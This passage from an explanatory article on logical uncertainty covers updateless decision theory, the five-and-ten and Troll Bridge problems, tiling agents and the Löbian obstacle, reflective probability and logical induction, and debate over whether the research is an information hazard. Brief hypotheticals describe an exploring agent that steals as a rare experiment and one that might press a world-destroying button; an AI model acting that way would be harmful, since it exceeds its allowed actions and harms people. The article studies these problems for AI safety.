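where M(f, E) is the probability that the module gives to E if the agent follows f. It picks the best table and looks up the entry for the input it has received. The copies can then settle on "A if told 1, B if told 2". LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the theory in this later form, as following the policy that is best by the agent's prior beliefs.

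A card game from Demski and Garrabrant shows why an agent might want to ignore what it has just seen. Alice draws a High or a Low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. If Alice holds a Low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs her 25 cents if Bob says 50%. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is High, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a High card. That policy costs 50 cents on average. Never showing the card costs 25 cents every time, so an updateless agent keeps even a Low card hidden.

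The theory works well when the agent's initial beliefs cover every situation it could meet. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a realistic agent could have such beliefs, because it must be able to think of new possibilities.

### The five-and-ten problem

Treating a decision as a logical fact can go wrong even when nothing copies or predicts the agent and the agent has no doubt about the world. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of its surroundings, which pays out whatever amount it takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "taking 5 yields x, and taking 10 yields y". If it proves such a statement with x larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

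One would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the $10, but there is a problem. Let S now be the statement "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0". In formal logic, "taking 10 yields 0" means only that the agent either doesn't take the 10 or gets 0.

1. Suppose S is provable. If the agent searches long enough, it finds a proof. Since 5 is larger than 0, it takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the surroundings pay $5.
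3. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's theory, Peano arithmetic, can prove this, because steps 1 to 3 only trace what two known programs do.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves S.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem states that if a sufficiently strong theory proves "if S is provable, then S", then it proves S. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved "if S is provable, then S" but did not prove S. Then adding "not S" to its axioms would not cause a contradiction. The enlarged theory would prove that S is not provable from the original axioms, because this follows from "not S" and "if S is provable, then S". But proving that S is not provable from the original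 axioms amounts to proving that adding "not S" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory would prove its own consistency, which Gödel ruled out.

The agent in this example loses $5 because it acts on a statement that is true only because the agent acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of S a spurious proof and stress that the mistake is stable, so the agent can't correct it by thinking for longer.

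Changing the search order helps only in easy cases. An agent that looks for the shortest proof about both actions will take the $10 here, because it is very easy to prove that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10. But if the environment determines the same payoffs in a more complicated way, the proof of the real payoffs gets longer while the spurious proof barely changes, and the agent takes the $5 again.

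Adding some doubt often fails too. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95%. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that almost always takes the path on the left. It knows that a cosmic ray might damage its circuits and send it right, so it can calculate what would happen if it went right. It predicts a bad outcome because it expects a damaged agent to do many other foolish things. If it keeps going left only for this reason, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

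The agent in the five-and-ten problem needed a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would be the case if a logically false statement were true. Once it is a theorem that the agent takes the $5, "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" and "if it takes the $10, it gets $10" are both true in the sense of formal logic, but only the second seems to describe correctly what it would have received. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents that are part of their environments need a decision theory that can handle such counterfactuals. They discuss one attempt based on diagrams of what depends on what and another based on searching for proofs.

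People rarely have this problem. Someone about to take $10 might make the odd prediction that they would have to be blind to take the $5, but they still take the $10. The question is also easy for an outside observer, who can replace the agent's program with another one and see how much money it would get. Demski and Garrabrant reply that such an observer has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of the difficulty. The agent has to make that separation from inside the world.

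Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) describes the usual patch, the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it will not take some action must immediately take that action. In the five-and-ten problem, Peano arithmetic proves that taking the $10 yields $10. If it also proved that taking the $10 yields $0, the two results would imply that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would find this proof and take the $10 because of the rule, so arithmetic would have proved something false about what a program does when run. So if arithmetic is consistent, no spurious proof about the $10 exists.

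### A bet on a digit of pi

Nesov also proposed a version of counterfactual mugging in which a digit of pi replaces the coin. Suppose the predictor calculates the millionth digit. If it is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is even, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each case 50%. To this agent, being the sort that pays is worth

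0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Now suppose the agent calculates the digit and finds that it is odd. Paying would cost $100 and bring nothing. The same is true after a coin has landed heads, but it was logically possible for the coin to land tails, while an even millionth digit would contradict arithmetic.

There is a good argument for paying. Suppose the agent must write another program to face the bet and will keep whatever that program wins. The agent can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. Deciding whether the program should pay is the same as accepting or declining a bet worth $4,950, so the agent should write a program that pays even when it has a proof that the digit is odd. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* points out that, from the program's point of view, the request looks like being asked for money because 2 + 2 = 4, yet an agent that would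 refuse has a reason to replace itself with one that pays. According to LessWrong's article, such self-modification is inherently risky.

One reply is that the agent's earlier self would never have accepted a bet on whether 2 + 2 = 4, because it would have known the answer. Whether the agent should pay then depends on how much it knew at the point from which it judges the bet. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) contrasts a "smart" agent with a "stupid" one that can't calculate the digit and should agree to pay. A smart agent can't work out from the bet itself how stupid it should pretend to be.

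The predictor's task is also unclear. Suppose the digit is even, and the predictor wants to know whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been odd. If the predictor runs the agent's program, the program calculates the digit and gets an even number. The predictor could give the program a false report, or edit the program so that the calculation returns "odd". This edit is easy if one subroutine handles digits of pi, but it is hard to see which lines to edit to find out what the agent would do if 1 were even. Different predictors could edit the same agent differently and reach different conclusions.

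In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, one participant suggests that the predictor should conclude that the agent would pay if the shortest proof that "an odd digit implies that the agent pays" is much shorter than the shortest proof that "an odd digit implies that the agent refuses". Another participant objects that there might be a very short proof that the digit is even. That proof would imply both statements, since anything follows from a false supposition, and the agent could lose the $10,000 for reasons unrelated to its own policy.

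How the predictor picked the digit also matters. If it chose a position at random, or tossed a coin to decide whether odd or even should cost the agent money, the bet is much like the original one. But a predictor that knows pi could offer the bet only on odd digits and collect $100 each time. Always paying is sensible only if the agent has some reason to think the predictor isn't doing this.

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, by Wei Dai, applies the same question to negotiation. An agent that values only paperclips controls a universe that could produce 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If a certain digit of pi had been different, an agent that values only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce 10^10 staples or 10^20 paperclips. Before anyone knew the digit, both would have gained from agreeing that whoever got control would make what the other wanted,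 because each would have exchanged a 50% chance of 10^10 for a 50% chance of 10^20. The paperclip agent now knows the digit, and the staples agent asks it to honour a deal that they never made. Wei Dai then considers parties who are building an AI together and must choose whether to fix the weight of each side's goals now or let the AI decide once it knows more logical facts. They will probably get the weights wrong if they decide now, but waiting may lose them deals that depended on their ignorance.

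A logical inductor seems to let an agent choose how much ignorance to decide from. The agent could pick its policy using the market's prices from some early day, before they reflected the digit, and follow that policy on later days. But the logical induction criterion allows any prices on a particular day. If the early price of "the digit is odd" happened to be 99.5 cents, the agent would expect a policy of paying to lose $49.50 on average. Later prices may be more sensible, but they may also already reflect the digit. Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, has many reservations about this kind of "logical updatelessness" and thinks it might create serious problems when several agents interact. He still regards it as the best hope for problems such as counterfactual mugging.

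### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule protects an agent from the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, but not from another one. In *Troll Bridge*, whose results Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat, an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and not crossing is worth 0.

In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest value, and stays off the bridge by default. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10, but the agent crosses anyway. It must have proved a better value for crossing. Together, the two values imply that the agent doesn't cross, but arithmetic can also prove that it does, by tracing the program. So arithmetic is inconsistent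 and the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem it is provable, and the agent stays off the bridge.

Demski objects to the agent's reason for not crossing. The agent is certain that crossing would have destroyed the bridge, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the decision itself, since an agent that acts only on proof can't establish that its own logic is consistent.

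An agent that weighs probabilities ought to do better. If it thought there was one chance in a million that it would cross for a dumb reason, crossing would be worth about 9.99998. Demski tests this with a logically omniscient agent that follows these rules:

- If it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses.
- If it gives staying probability 0, it stays.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value, and stays if they are equal.

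The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the rule about probability 0, which is a form of the chicken rule. Suppose again that crossing provably yields −10, and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of everything provable, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It must therefore have crossed because of the rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. The claim that crossing yields −10 is again true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent becomes certain that crossing is bad, however unlikely it thought it was to cross because of the rule. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a point.

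According to Demski, the agent doesn't need to be logically omniscient for this to happen. It only has to accept the proofs it sees and eventually see this one. A commenter objects that a limited agent can find only finitely many proofs, so the standard form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply to what it can prove. Demski answers that Andrew Critch has proved a version for bounded proof searches, though it needs extra assumptions. Demski also states that a logical inductor could cross the bridge safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, then find the proof and stop crossing. He omits the proof of this, so it is weaker evidence than the two arguments above.

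One commenter defends the agent's reasoning in the logical version as sensible: if I crossed, I must have proved that it was safe, which means I proved my own consistency, which means I am inconsistent. Demski considers this a mistake and compares it to that of a chess player who sees that putting the queen in danger forces checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move because only poor players endanger their queens and a poor player would bungle the remaining moves. By the end of the exchange, Demski accepts that this criticism may not apply to an agent that requires proof. It applies much better to the probabilistic agent, which could cross as a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think that crossing is dumb.

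### Proposed repairs

The most obvious fix is to have the agent experiment. Under a policy called epsilon-exploration, the agent takes a random action with some small probability, so it eventually tries every action and learns what results. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, it would sometimes take the $10 and see that it got $10. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as special and fail to generalise from them.

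An agent that sometimes acts at random can still draw the wrong conclusion from the results. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer might overlook a theft that the agent commits only as a rare random experiment, so stealing would look profitable whenever the agent tried it. But an agent that stole as a policy would never get the job. Exploration can also be dangerous, since an agent that tries every action would eventually press a button that destroyed the world. Exploration doesn't solve Troll Bridge either. An agent that crosses at random isn't doing so because crossing is a good idea, so Demski lets the troll blow up the bridge then too, and a similar proof still works.

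Under another proposal, if one claim about what an action would lead to has a much shorter proof than the rival claims, the agent believes it. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier form of Troll Bridge that was aimed at this idea. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that this yields 10. Suppose it takes action 1. Then Peano arithmetic proves both that action 1 yields 10 and that the agent takes action 1, so it proves its own consistency. It is therefore inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem, and action 1 yields 0. This argument is a short proof that taking action 1 yields 0, but if Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, taking action 1 would have yielded 10.

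In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, a commenter suggests that the agent could stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof, or return to its earlier beliefs after reaching it. Demski replies that this replaces one hard problem with another. Because the proof is short, the agent would have to stop early, and early beliefs are often bad. Returning to earlier beliefs is also risky. For example, a predictor might reward one action and punish all others, but only if the agent has noticed the scheme. An agent that noticed it and then erased the discovery would no longer know how to earn the reward, and the predictor would still punish it.

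In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes separating two kinds of belief that the probabilistic agent treats as one. A conditional expectation is what the agent expects on learning that it has crossed, and this expectation has to be consistent with proofs. The agent chooses using counterfactual expectations, which would only have to come true for actions it actually takes. Demski argues that the two should agree in real situations, because otherwise a bookmaker could exploit the difference. But they need not agree within a supposition that turns out to be false.

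This blocks the proof in Troll Bridge. Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectation is 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Suppose also, as the argument requires, that crossing provably yields −10. The conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent might therefore cross because crossing looks good, and the troll would have no reason to blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing yields −10 would then no longer imply that it does, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The agent crosses and gets 10, and both expectations were right.

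It is hard to make the expectations agree in real situations without forcing them to agree everywhere. Demski illustrates this with a repeated Newcomb's problem that has $1 in the small box and $10 or nothing in the big one. One hypothesis treats the prediction as fixed, so taking both boxes always brings $1 more than taking the big box alone. Under a rival hypothesis, taking only the big box brings $10 and taking both brings $1. Suppose the agent takes the big box alone and gets $10. The first hypothesis now implies that taking both would have brought $11. The agent's experience can't refute this, because the agent didn't take both. Traders in a logical inductor that bet on the correct figure of $1 may never get their money back.

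Conditional bets might help. They return everyone's stake if the condition turns out to be false, so no one can win money from a wrong belief about an action the agent didn't take. But conditional bets built in the ordinary way respond to proofs, which would bring the Troll Bridge argument back. Demski wants bets that don't respond to proofs in this way, which he admits is a radical departure from the standard formula for conditional probability. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* worries that an agent built like this would ignore conclusive evidence that its expectations were wrong. Demski accepts that the agent could in principle disagree with a proof, and says any solution needs something like this. He thinks the approach has a high chance of basically solving the problem of counterfactuals, but he hadn't built a working version when he wrote.

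Learning systems that don't reason about proofs may avoid the issue. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only partly. In the discussion of Demski's 2021 post, a proponent of the theory suggests using it to study Troll Bridge but doesn't know what would result. Demski finds it plausible that such learners would handle the bridge well, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that failed on it. He adds that this might not explain what the correct reasoning is.

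The agent that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer described in 2023 works similarly. It can test a hypothesis that recommends taking the $10 and predicts a payoff of $10, find that the prediction is correct, and keep taking the $10 without proving anything about itself. A troll that blew up the bridge during every test could still stop the agent from learning to cross. Demski finds this failure much less worrying, because it isn't irrational to avoid something that has caused harm on every attempt, whereas the agent in Troll Bridge avoids a bridge that would have held.

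## Trusting a successor whose reasoning cannot be checked in advance

A program that controls the gates of a dam, and must never flood the town downstream, might be able to write a better program to replace itself. It can read every line of the replacement, but it can't work out what the replacement will do in every situation. If it could, the replacement would be no smarter. Deciding whether to hand over the gates therefore involves logical uncertainty about what the replacement will compute.

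Soares and Fallenstein call reasoning about smarter agents Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds more capable than their own. In their example, existing methods of checking software could show that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. But an artificial general that has to run a whole war will think of strategies nobody listed in advance, so one can only judge it by how it reasons.

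Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an agent might want something close to formal proof before making such a change to itself, as engineers often do for autopilot software. Even an agent that is 99.9% sure of each change has only about a 37% chance of making 1,000 changes without a mistake, if the mistakes are independent.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled self-modification with "tiling" agents. The abstract of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. According to LessWrong's *tiling agents*, trust in a purely logical setting means that the agent can prove that whatever its successors conclude will be true.

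Suppose the dam program moves a gate only if it has proved, in a theory T, that the move is safe. T contains Peano arithmetic and a description of the dam. The replacement follows the same rule and uses the same theory, but it can search for proofs much faster. To approve the replacement, the dam program would like to argue as follows:

1. The replacement makes a move only if T proves that the move is safe.
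2. If T proves that a move is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore every move the replacement makes is safe.

The dam program can establish step 1 by reading the replacement's code. Step 2 is the obstacle because, by Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves that this move is safe, then it is safe" only if T proves that the move is safe. The dam program would therefore have to prove separately that each move the replacement might make is safe, which is the work the replacement was meant to take over.

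Giving a theory an axiom that everything the theory itself proves is true would not fix this. The theory would then prove "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2", and so, by Löb's theorem, it would prove that 1 = 2.

A theory can safely trust a weaker one, however. Let T0 be the original theory. T1 adds, for every statement S, the axiom "if T0 proves S, then S", and T2 adds the same axioms about T1. Now run the argument through two generations:

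- A parent that reasons in T2 can approve a child that reasons in T1, because T2 proves that any move T1 proves safe is safe.
- The child can approve a grandchild that reasons in T0, for the same reason one level down.
- The grandchild can't approve a successor that reasons in T0, because T0 doesn't prove that its own conclusions are true.

Starting with T100 would allow a hundred handovers, but each successor would still trust less mathematics than its parent, which is odd if the successor is meant to be an improvement. The obstacle comes from requiring a proof of safety with every proposed change, which is a common suggestion.

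Soares and Fallenstein concede that the problem may look like an artefact of formal logic, since practical agents will have to reason with uncertainty, but they argue that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They add that he did not show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors.

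### Probabilities that describe themselves

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried a probabilistic approach in the 2013 draft *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They started from Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a predicate "true" that applies correctly to all its own sentences. A language with such a predicate could express the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which would be true if false and false if true.

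One standard response is a tower of languages, each able to discuss truth only in the languages below it, like the tower of theories described earlier. Another is to call some sentences neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that this leaves many useful sentences about a system's own reasoning undefined, not just the paradoxes. The four researchers instead gave the language a symbol for probability, so that its sentences could describe the reasoner's own degrees of belief.

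Let P be a coherent assignment of probabilities to all the sentences of this language. Their reflection principle says that for every sentence A and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

In other words, if the probability of A lies strictly between two fractions, the reasoner is certain that it does.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, tests this principle on the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the reasoner gives the sentence 40%, the principle makes it certain that the probability it assigned is between 35% and 45%. It is then certain that the sentence is false and must give it 0, which contradicts the 40%. If the reasoner gives the sentence 20%, the same argument makes it certain that the sentence is true, which contradicts the 20%. The argument rules out every probability except exactly 30%.

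If the reasoner knew that its probability was exactly 30%, it would know that the sentence was false, and the paradox would return. But the principle only provides certainty about ranges. The reasoner is sure that its probability is between 29.999% and 30.001%, but does not know which side of 30% it is on. Yudkowsky describes it as assigning about a 30% chance to being slightly under and 70% to being slightly over. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows that this imprecision is essential, because no coherent P satisfies a stronger version of the principle that also works in reverse, under which the reasoner is certain of a range only when its probability lies strictly inside it.

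The proof that a suitable P exists pairs each coherent assignment Q with the set of all coherent assignments that describe Q correctly. An assignment describes Q correctly if it gives probability 1 to every true statement that one of Q's probabilities lies strictly between two fractions. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalises the one behind logical induction's prices, guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set and therefore describes itself correctly.

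### What an agent would still lack

The proof shows that such a P exists but not how to calculate it, and no program can calculate a coherent P over arithmetic exactly.

The reasoner also can't be certain of the reflection principle. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the principle would make the reasoner certain of this, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. So P(G) must be 1. A reasoner that was certain of the principle and of its own coherence could follow this argument and become certain that P(G) = 1. But "P(G) = 1" means that G is false, so the reasoner would have to give G probability 0, which contradicts P(G) = 1.

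Even a little confidence in the principle would have been useful, because the reasoner could have assumed it and worked out what followed. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the reasoner cannot have even that much confidence in one version of the principle combined with coherence. A later variant, which uses expected values instead of probabilities, allows certainty about its own reflection principle for some choices of quantity.

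Yudkowsky said that the Löbian obstacle remained. He wanted a version that a program could compute and a worked example of an agent using it to modify itself. A comment below his post gives a reason to expect trouble with the worked example. The commenter proposes a choice between option A, which pays $10 if a sentence G is false and nothing if it is true, and option B, which always pays $5. G is the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.1", so its probability is exactly 10% and A has an expected value of $9. Yet an agent that follows UDT can satisfy every condition on P and still choose B.

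The agent is certain that it will take B, so the probability of G given A is 0 divided by 0. From the reflection principle, the agent can conclude only that its probability of taking A is smaller than any positive fraction, so it can still believe that G would probably be true if it took A. This is another case of the five-and-ten problem. Another commenter reports similar cases and suspects that the principle is too weak for an agent that compares actions this way.

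### Whether the question came too early

In an online discussion of the 2013 paper, a critic argued that researchers should first understand logical uncertainty in general. Researchers did not yet know what principles justify thinking that P ≠ NP, an open conjecture in computer science, is more likely true than false. The critic also asked whether probabilities were the right tool. One of the researchers replied that Gaifman's work and later proposals at least gave coherent answers, and that probability was a good best guess even though the usual betting arguments for it don't quite work for logical uncertainty.

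The critic wanted a mathematical intuition module, like the one in UDT, rather than the paper's formalism. Given a description of the beliefs it would reach with more time or memory, the module would expect them to be more accurate than its current ones. That expectation would justify building a more powerful version of itself, or just thinking for longer. The researcher answered that saying what makes beliefs accurate requires a notion of truth, so defining one was a natural first step.

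Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge the same objection in their agenda, but reply that studying successors can show what a theory of logical uncertainty must be able to do. Later work mostly supports the critic. Logical induction began as a general account of belief under logical uncertainty, and its developers then proved that it has nearly the property the critic had asked for. But it handles the 30% sentence much as the earlier paper did, so the work on reflection had anticipated part of the answer.

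### How a logical inductor trusts its later beliefs

A logical inductor learns what probabilities it assigns. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can quickly list a sequence of claims about the inductor's probabilities each day, the inductor eventually gives the true claims probabilities near 1 and the false ones probabilities near 0, apart from borderline cases.

The inductor also stops predicting that its beliefs will move in a particular direction. If it assigns equal probability to a claim's price being 90 cents or 30 cents next month, today's price should be about 60 cents. If today's price were 20 cents, a trader could buy now and expect to sell at a profit later. Like the earlier theorems, this one holds in the long run for quickly computable sequences of claims.

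The self-trust theorem goes further. Roughly, for any probability p,

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) > p) is at least p.

An inductor might assign a 20% probability to the claim that some program will eventually halt. But on the assumption that it will later assign the claim a probability above 95%, it now assigns the claim at least 95%. It treats a future change in its probability as a sign that it will have found a good reason for the change.

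Complete trust would be a mistake because of sentences such as "my probability for this sentence next month will be below 50%". If next month's probability is 50% or higher, the sentence is false, so an inductor given that information now should assign the sentence a low probability. The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp cut-off at p with a gradual one. An inductor given that its later probability will be exactly 50% assigns the sentence a very low probability, but if given only that it will be extremely close to 50%, it assigns roughly 50%.

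Inductors can come to trust theories stronger than their own. An inductor that starts from Peano arithmetic learns to assign high probability to the claim that the usual axioms of set theory yield no contradiction in proofs up to any computable length, if those axioms are consistent. It also learns to reject inconsistent theories that a program can quickly list, even when the shortest contradiction is very long. This is progress over proof-based agents, which can trust only theories weaker than their own, although a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

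This trust extends only to the beliefs the same inductor will hold after more computation, not to a replacement with a different design. Accurate beliefs also wouldn't be enough to make the later self's choices trustworthy. In counterfactual mugging, a later self that has seen the coin land heads will correctly believe that paying only costs money, and will refuse. The earlier self could agree with all of its beliefs and still want to force it to pay. As with the inductor's other guarantees, trust in the later beliefs may also be misplaced at the time the inductor has to decide.

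### Trusting a later choice

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance to modify the other agent, it would not prefer to do so. An agent tiles if its earlier selves trust its later ones in this sense. The definition also covers people deciding whether to trust an AI system, and an AI system that does not want to interfere when people change it.

The argument begins with the version of UDT that picks a whole table of responses at once, and it assumes that the world rewards an agent only for how it behaves, not for how it thinks. If a robot's best plan is to rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it will later turn left, it could do just as well by pretending to use the iron and then turning left. Every plan that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it, so the robot never strictly prefers to modify itself.

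Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has already fixed all its responses has no later decision to trust. They therefore consider the earlier version of UDT, which chooses one response at a time and doesn't know what it will choose in other situations. This agent can have good reason to interfere with its own choices, because of the coordination flaw that led Wei Dai to revise the theory. Suppose it presses a button twice, with its memory erased in between, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, and would gain by forcing itself to press green both times.

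Their main theorem assumes that such coordination problems don't arise, that each self-modification changes only one later response, and that no self-modification leads to another. Forcing a later self to take a particular action is worth no more than letting it take the best available one. The agent knows that its later self chooses by the same rule, so it expects to gain nothing from interfering, even if it doesn't know which action the later self will take.

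This is the kind of trust the dam program needed, but it rests on a strong assumption. The agent must value "my later self will do whatever is best" at least as highly as it would if it knew what the best action was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that the assumption almost breaks the rule against predicting a smarter agent. The later self also has the same initial beliefs and decision rule, so the theorem gives the agent a reason not to tamper with itself but no reason to approve a more capable design.

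They hope to replace this assumption with a realistic account of logical uncertainty, which they prefer to call computational uncertainty, starting from logical induction. UDT relies on the agent's initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's initial beliefs can be almost anything. They want the agent to act as if it had learned from later thinking whenever that would help it.

A variant of counterfactual mugging illustrates this. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first, and the agent sees some practice tosses. On the next toss, a predictor asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads, and gives it $100 if the coin lands tails and the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should pay when its estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. Ten heads in ten practice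 tosses raise the estimate to 11/12, so it should refuse. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay.

For logical uncertainty, it isn't clear what corresponds to a practice toss. An agent's beliefs change as it thinks, even if it sees nothing new. Demski and colleagues propose treating all its current probabilities, taken together, as the observation. But a sentence that states them all is far longer than any sentence the inductor has yet given a probability. Eisenstat has an unpublished modification of logical induction that extends its probabilities to such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this, with some further conditions, would be enough for a better theorem about trust. Earlier work with Martín Soto in 2023 produced a version of UDT based on logical induction, but they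 say it was not a very good one, and it led to no theorem about trust.

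## The argument that publishing on logical uncertainty is hazardous

A machine that judges unproved claims well is useful to its owner whether or not the owner cares about safety. In 2012 and 2013, a few people on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, wondered whether this made it unwise to publish research on logical uncertainty. Their argument is scattered across comments and not fully worked out. Wei Dai, who devised UDT, was the main person to raise the worry. The comments use the terms of the time, "Friendly AI" for powerful AI that serves human interests and "unfriendly AI" for powerful AI that doesn't.

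### What the commenters wrote

The worry began with decision theory. In early 2012, LessWrong users were discussing a report by the Singularity Institute (renamed MIRI in 2013) on a two-day workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit. The workshop had considered whether to speed up whole brain emulation, which would copy a human brain into software accurately enough for the copy to think like the original. The group's best guess was no, mostly because doing so would tend to make superhuman AI arrive sooner. Wei Dai asked whether the same reasoning counted against speeding up AI built from scratch. He was told that it did, and that Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had already said so.

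Wei Dai thought the remaining option, advancing Friendly AI faster than AI in general, looked really hard. He wrote that he had mostly stopped working on decision theory because "it seems to help UFAI as much as ..." (unfriendly and Friendly AI). The only safe topics he could see were ethics and the study of philosophical method, and he doubted that extra resources would help either much.

Another participant praised his prudence and raised the topic of logical uncertainty. This person thought there was a real possibility that researchers must solve self-reference and logical uncertainty before they can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people do.

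Logical uncertainty came up as the main suspected hazard in a 2012 discussion about getting papers written. In *Is community-collaborative article production possible?*, Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute estimated that 30 to 60 papers' worth of material existed only in blog posts, mailing lists and people's heads, and proposed writing contests to turn it into articles. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it and had worked on proof-based versions of UDT, replied that he had started a paper but given up, because he hated the writing and gave a lot of weight to Wei Dai's opinion that publishing UDT might be dangerous. His reply, which ended with a smiley, added that Wei Dai now seemed to think that "the really dangerous topic is logical uncertainty" and that Slepnev's mathematical ideas were a nice distraction from it.

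Asked for a response, Wei Dai said he wasn't sure anyone should take his thoughts on the topic that seriously. He was "quite confused, uncertain, and conflicted", and part of him just wanted to see the puzzles solved. He said his private remark to Slepnev had been a joke, and he didn't think it mattered much whether papers on proof-based theories drew people away from logical uncertainty. He neither confirmed nor withdrew the idea that logical uncertainty was dangerous.

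The plainest statement of the worry is a comment, also from 2012, in a discussion of how an AI could safely rewrite itself. It says that working on logical uncertainty and publishing the results "may be bad for AI risk because it helps AGI, not just FAI", whereas the problem of reflection, or how an agent can trust its own later reasoning, "seems to be more specific to FAI". It also says that Friendly AI will need a solution to logical uncertainty, so on this view the research is both necessary and possibly harmful.

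After the Institute became MIRI, somebody asked Wei Dai, who was due to attend one of its workshops, whether he worried about making the danger worse. He answered that he was human and had conflicting motivations, and that he was going because he was curious where the participants would take decision theory.

In these public comments, the commenters conjecture that a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful to the wrong people, though the person who did most to raise this concern hedged it. The comments describe no dangerous method, algorithm or system design, and they don't estimate what the theory would let anyone build. The plainest of them also mentions a discussion on a decision theory mailing list.

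### The argument in four premises

None of the comments gives the whole argument, but together they suggest one like this:

1. People who build AGI need a theory of logical uncertainty, or would gain a great deal from one.
2. The theory helps careless builders at least as much as careful ones.
3. Publishing research on it brings the theory to them sooner.
4. The time lost does more harm than the theory does good for safety.

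The argument's conclusion is that it is better not to publish, at least for now. The commenters thought it a reasonable guess that the theory would be useful to AGI builders, but offered little evidence for it. The argument fails if that guess is wrong, and it can also fail at any of the other three steps.

### Hazards from true information

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for this sort of risk, which arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts such hazards partly by what people pass on. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a data hazard. A general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, creates an idea hazard if a capable reader can work out the details alone. Drawing attention to a potent fact that is already public creates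 an attention hazard.

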